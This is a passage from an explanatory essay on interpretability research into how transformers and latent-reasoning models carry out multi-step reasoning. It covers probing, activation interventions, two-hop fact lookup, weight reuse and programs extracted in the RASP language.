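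This is the second half of the order test, which Ye and colleagues left out. It shows that changing an earlier step changes a later one. The swaps were coarse, though, because replacing every activation for "B = 2 + 3" replaces the digits 2 and 3 along with anything the model has computed from them. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that such activations carry mixed information. In other families of models, the question had a weak effect on the value written for B.

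Written reasoning also makes reuse easy, because the whole network runs again for every token. The same weights can compute 1 + 2 in one line and 2 + 3 in the next. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, gives the example of the "iteration head", an attention head that reads the latest result from the text and carries it into the next step. Each step may still be a table lookup, but the sequence of lookups forms a procedure that anyone can read in the text.

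### When the steps are hidden

Latent reasoning models also run the same network repeatedly, and their designers want each hidden step to do the work of a written one.

Liang and Pan tested this on their task of repeated multiplications and remainders. When the task had two or three such operations, every intermediate value formed in the hidden steps. In the two-operation version, probes could decode the intermediate value at all six hidden steps, but the network seemed to use it only early on. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, then restored the correct activations at one point at a time. Restoring them at the marker that opens the hidden steps recovered all the correct answers. Restoring them at the first hidden step recovered about 80%, and at the second about 70%, while restoring them at later steps recovered none.

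In problems with four or more steps, even those with 31, only the last one or two intermediate values were decodable. One explanation is that earlier values often barely affect the answer. With a modulus of 50, multiplying by 25 gives a remainder of 0 or 25, so after that step only whether the previous value was even or odd can affect the answer. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses some information about the previous value. A network can therefore often get the right answer from little more than the last few inputs.

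A prime modulus such as 41 has no such shortcuts, because every input preserves all the information about the previous value. With such a modulus, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer decodable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could directly control how many steps lose information. The hidden steps formed a full sequence only on short problems. On longer ones, the network used a shortcut if the task had one and mostly failed otherwise.

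Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied two kinds of latent reasoning model, Coconut and CODI, which use six hidden steps. They set the activations of each step to zero, one step at a time, and counted how often the final answer changed. On school mathematics, the answer changed in at least 10% to 20% of cases for several models, while on common-sense questions it mostly changed in less than 10%. The effect differed between steps and was often largest for the middle steps.

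Researchers tested whether the steps follow one another by zeroing one step and measuring how much this shifted the model's probabilities for the right answer, as read off at each later step. In models that write out their reasoning, most of the influence went from each step to the next. In the latent models, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early step straight to the last.

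Influence can skip steps even in a step-by-step procedure. To work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), a person needs the first sum only after finishing the second. In another latent model, researchers found the two intermediate values of three-step mathematics problems in the third and fifth of its six hidden steps, which would also make influence skip steps. But the written steps for the same kind of problem formed nearly a chain, so the structure of the problems can't fully explain the skipping. The measure also can't identify what a step contributes, because it records a shift in the answer's probabilities and not a change from one intermediate value to another. In addition, a vector of zeros is far from anything the network normally holds.

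### Learning every fact twice

Questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" are a good test of reuse, because both steps look up a fact about a person. If Bob's mother is Ann, Ann is the intermediate variable.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, turned the counting of table entries into an experiment. Take 1,000 people and 17 relations, where naming a person takes about 10 bits:

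| Method | Facts to store | Bits | Answers a new question if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table of two-step answers | 289,000 | 2.9 million | never |
| Two tables, one for each step | 34,000 | 340,000 | it has seen each fact in the same step |
| One table, used twice | 17,000 | 170,000 | it has seen each fact anywhere |

Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits per weight. Johnston and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 250,000 fictional people and compared how much the networks learned with what each method would allow. When the networks answered directly, the two-table method fitted the results far better than the others. When they wrote the intermediate person first, their capacity suggested they had learned each fact only once. The pattern of new questions they could answer also fitted the two-table method in every case.

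Probes failed to find the intermediate person in these networks, so counting gave better evidence of a two-step method than decoding did. The counting evidence isn't conclusive, because it assumes that the figure of 2 bits per weight is right, and the researchers' own networks stored about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts.

A standard transformer needs the second copy because each layer has its own weights. Once the middle layers have found Ann, the network can't return to the early layers to look up her boss. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found such a copy directly. The lower layers stored all the facts, and the upper layers stored a second copy of only those that had appeared as the second step of a training question.

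*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can fail at a task even when an intermediate variable can be decoded from its activations and the network uses that variable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts and on two-step questions that used only some of those facts. The intermediate person became decodable at the fifth layer. When they replaced the activations there with activations from a different fact about the same person, the network still answered correctly, but replacing them with noise lowered its success rate. The network therefore represented the person in the same way whichever fact had led to them, and it used that representation.

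The network did well on new questions if the second fact had appeared in that role during training. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could answer the single question about that fact. Besides training on more questions, another remedy is to use the same weights for both steps. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share the weights of the bottom four, the network could answer all kinds of new question. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports a similar result with a four-layer network that runs through its layers several times.

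*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network that had learned to combine facts could immediately use a newly learned fact in the first step of a question. When the second step needed the new fact, the network found the right intermediate person but could not complete that step.

These results also show how the architecture can impose an order on the steps. If a network finds Ann too late, the computation has already passed the layers that store the second step. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of a model's wrong answers.

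A lack of reuse is therefore poor evidence against a stepwise procedure, since a network with two copies of its facts still finds Ann before it finds her boss. Reuse can also be poor evidence for such a procedure, because a looped network's design forces it. But reuse does predict where a network will fail, which neither the probe nor the swap could do in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

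A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one set of parts could handle every column of a sum. Kruthoff's networks seem to have reused parts in this way, since they needed only a few examples to extend addition to longer numbers.

### Programs that work on longer inputs

If a network has learned a general rule, it should also work on inputs longer than those in training. Researchers can make this expectation more precise with RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that RASP programs can change each position separately, as an MLP does, or combine information across positions, as attention does. The paper also introduces RASP-L, a variant in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions, as in a language model. Transformers can easily represent short RASP-L programs,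 and researchers have conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that such programs can solve.

Such a program also supplies intermediate variables to look for. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (ICML 2026) studies networks that succeed on inputs unlike their training data and writes a RASP-L program for each task. For several of the tasks, linear probes could decode the program's intermediate values from the network's activations, and interventions showed that the directions the probes used were crucial for accuracy. The paper therefore provides evidence of decoding, use and transfer in the same networks. However, it reports only the interventions' effect on accuracy. Changing one value and getting the answer that the program gives for the new value would be stronger evidence.

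Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction and extracted programs from trained networks. They rewrote a small transformer as an equivalent program, then used interventions to remove every part that made little difference. They counted an extraction as successful if the remaining program matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

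The networks were trained on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying, extraction worked for the networks that handled the longer inputs and failed for the others. On formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), it worked for 9 of the 14 languages on which a network could handle longer inputs, and for none of the three on which no network could.

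Two of the extracted programs show that transfer and order are separate. One copies a string with no repeated characters. It first labels each position with the character before it, then finds the position whose label matches the character just written and outputs the character there. The second step needs the labels from the first, so the two steps must run in that order.

The other program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It counts all the opening and closing brackets at once, and allows a closing bracket if there are more opening ones so far. A probe for nesting depth could succeed on this network, since depth is the difference between the two counts, even though the network doesn't update the depth from one bracket to the next. The rule also works on strings longer than those in training, but its steps have hardly any order.

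Heuristics can also transfer to longer problems. A rule about last digits holds for numbers of any length, so a network that gets the last digit of very long sums right may not compute carries at all. A transfer test therefore has to check the intermediate variable as well as the answer. Ye and colleagues tested whether variables could be decoded in problems of up to 32 operations, but not whether the network used them. They also kept the solution patterns in the test problems separate from those in training. They estimate that problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion possible patterns, far more than a network with about 100 million weights could memorise. The network therefore can't be looking up whole solutions, but it could still be using memorised rules for parts of them.

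Changing the order of a problem's statements can expose a heuristic that changing its length does not. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models did multi-step arithmetic well on problems with a fixed layout, but largely failed when the statements were in random order. The models had been treating operations such as subtraction as if the order of the operands didn't matter.

Failure to transfer is weak evidence against a procedure because it can have many other causes. In networks that learn a separate vector for each position, the vectors for positions beyond the training length are never trained. Huang and colleagues avoided this by starting the training inputs at random positions. Even then, the random starting weights, the architecture and the stage of training all affected whether a network could handle longer inputs. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' Sokoban network already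 had a mechanism for extending routes, but they had to strengthen its weights before it could solve a much larger level.
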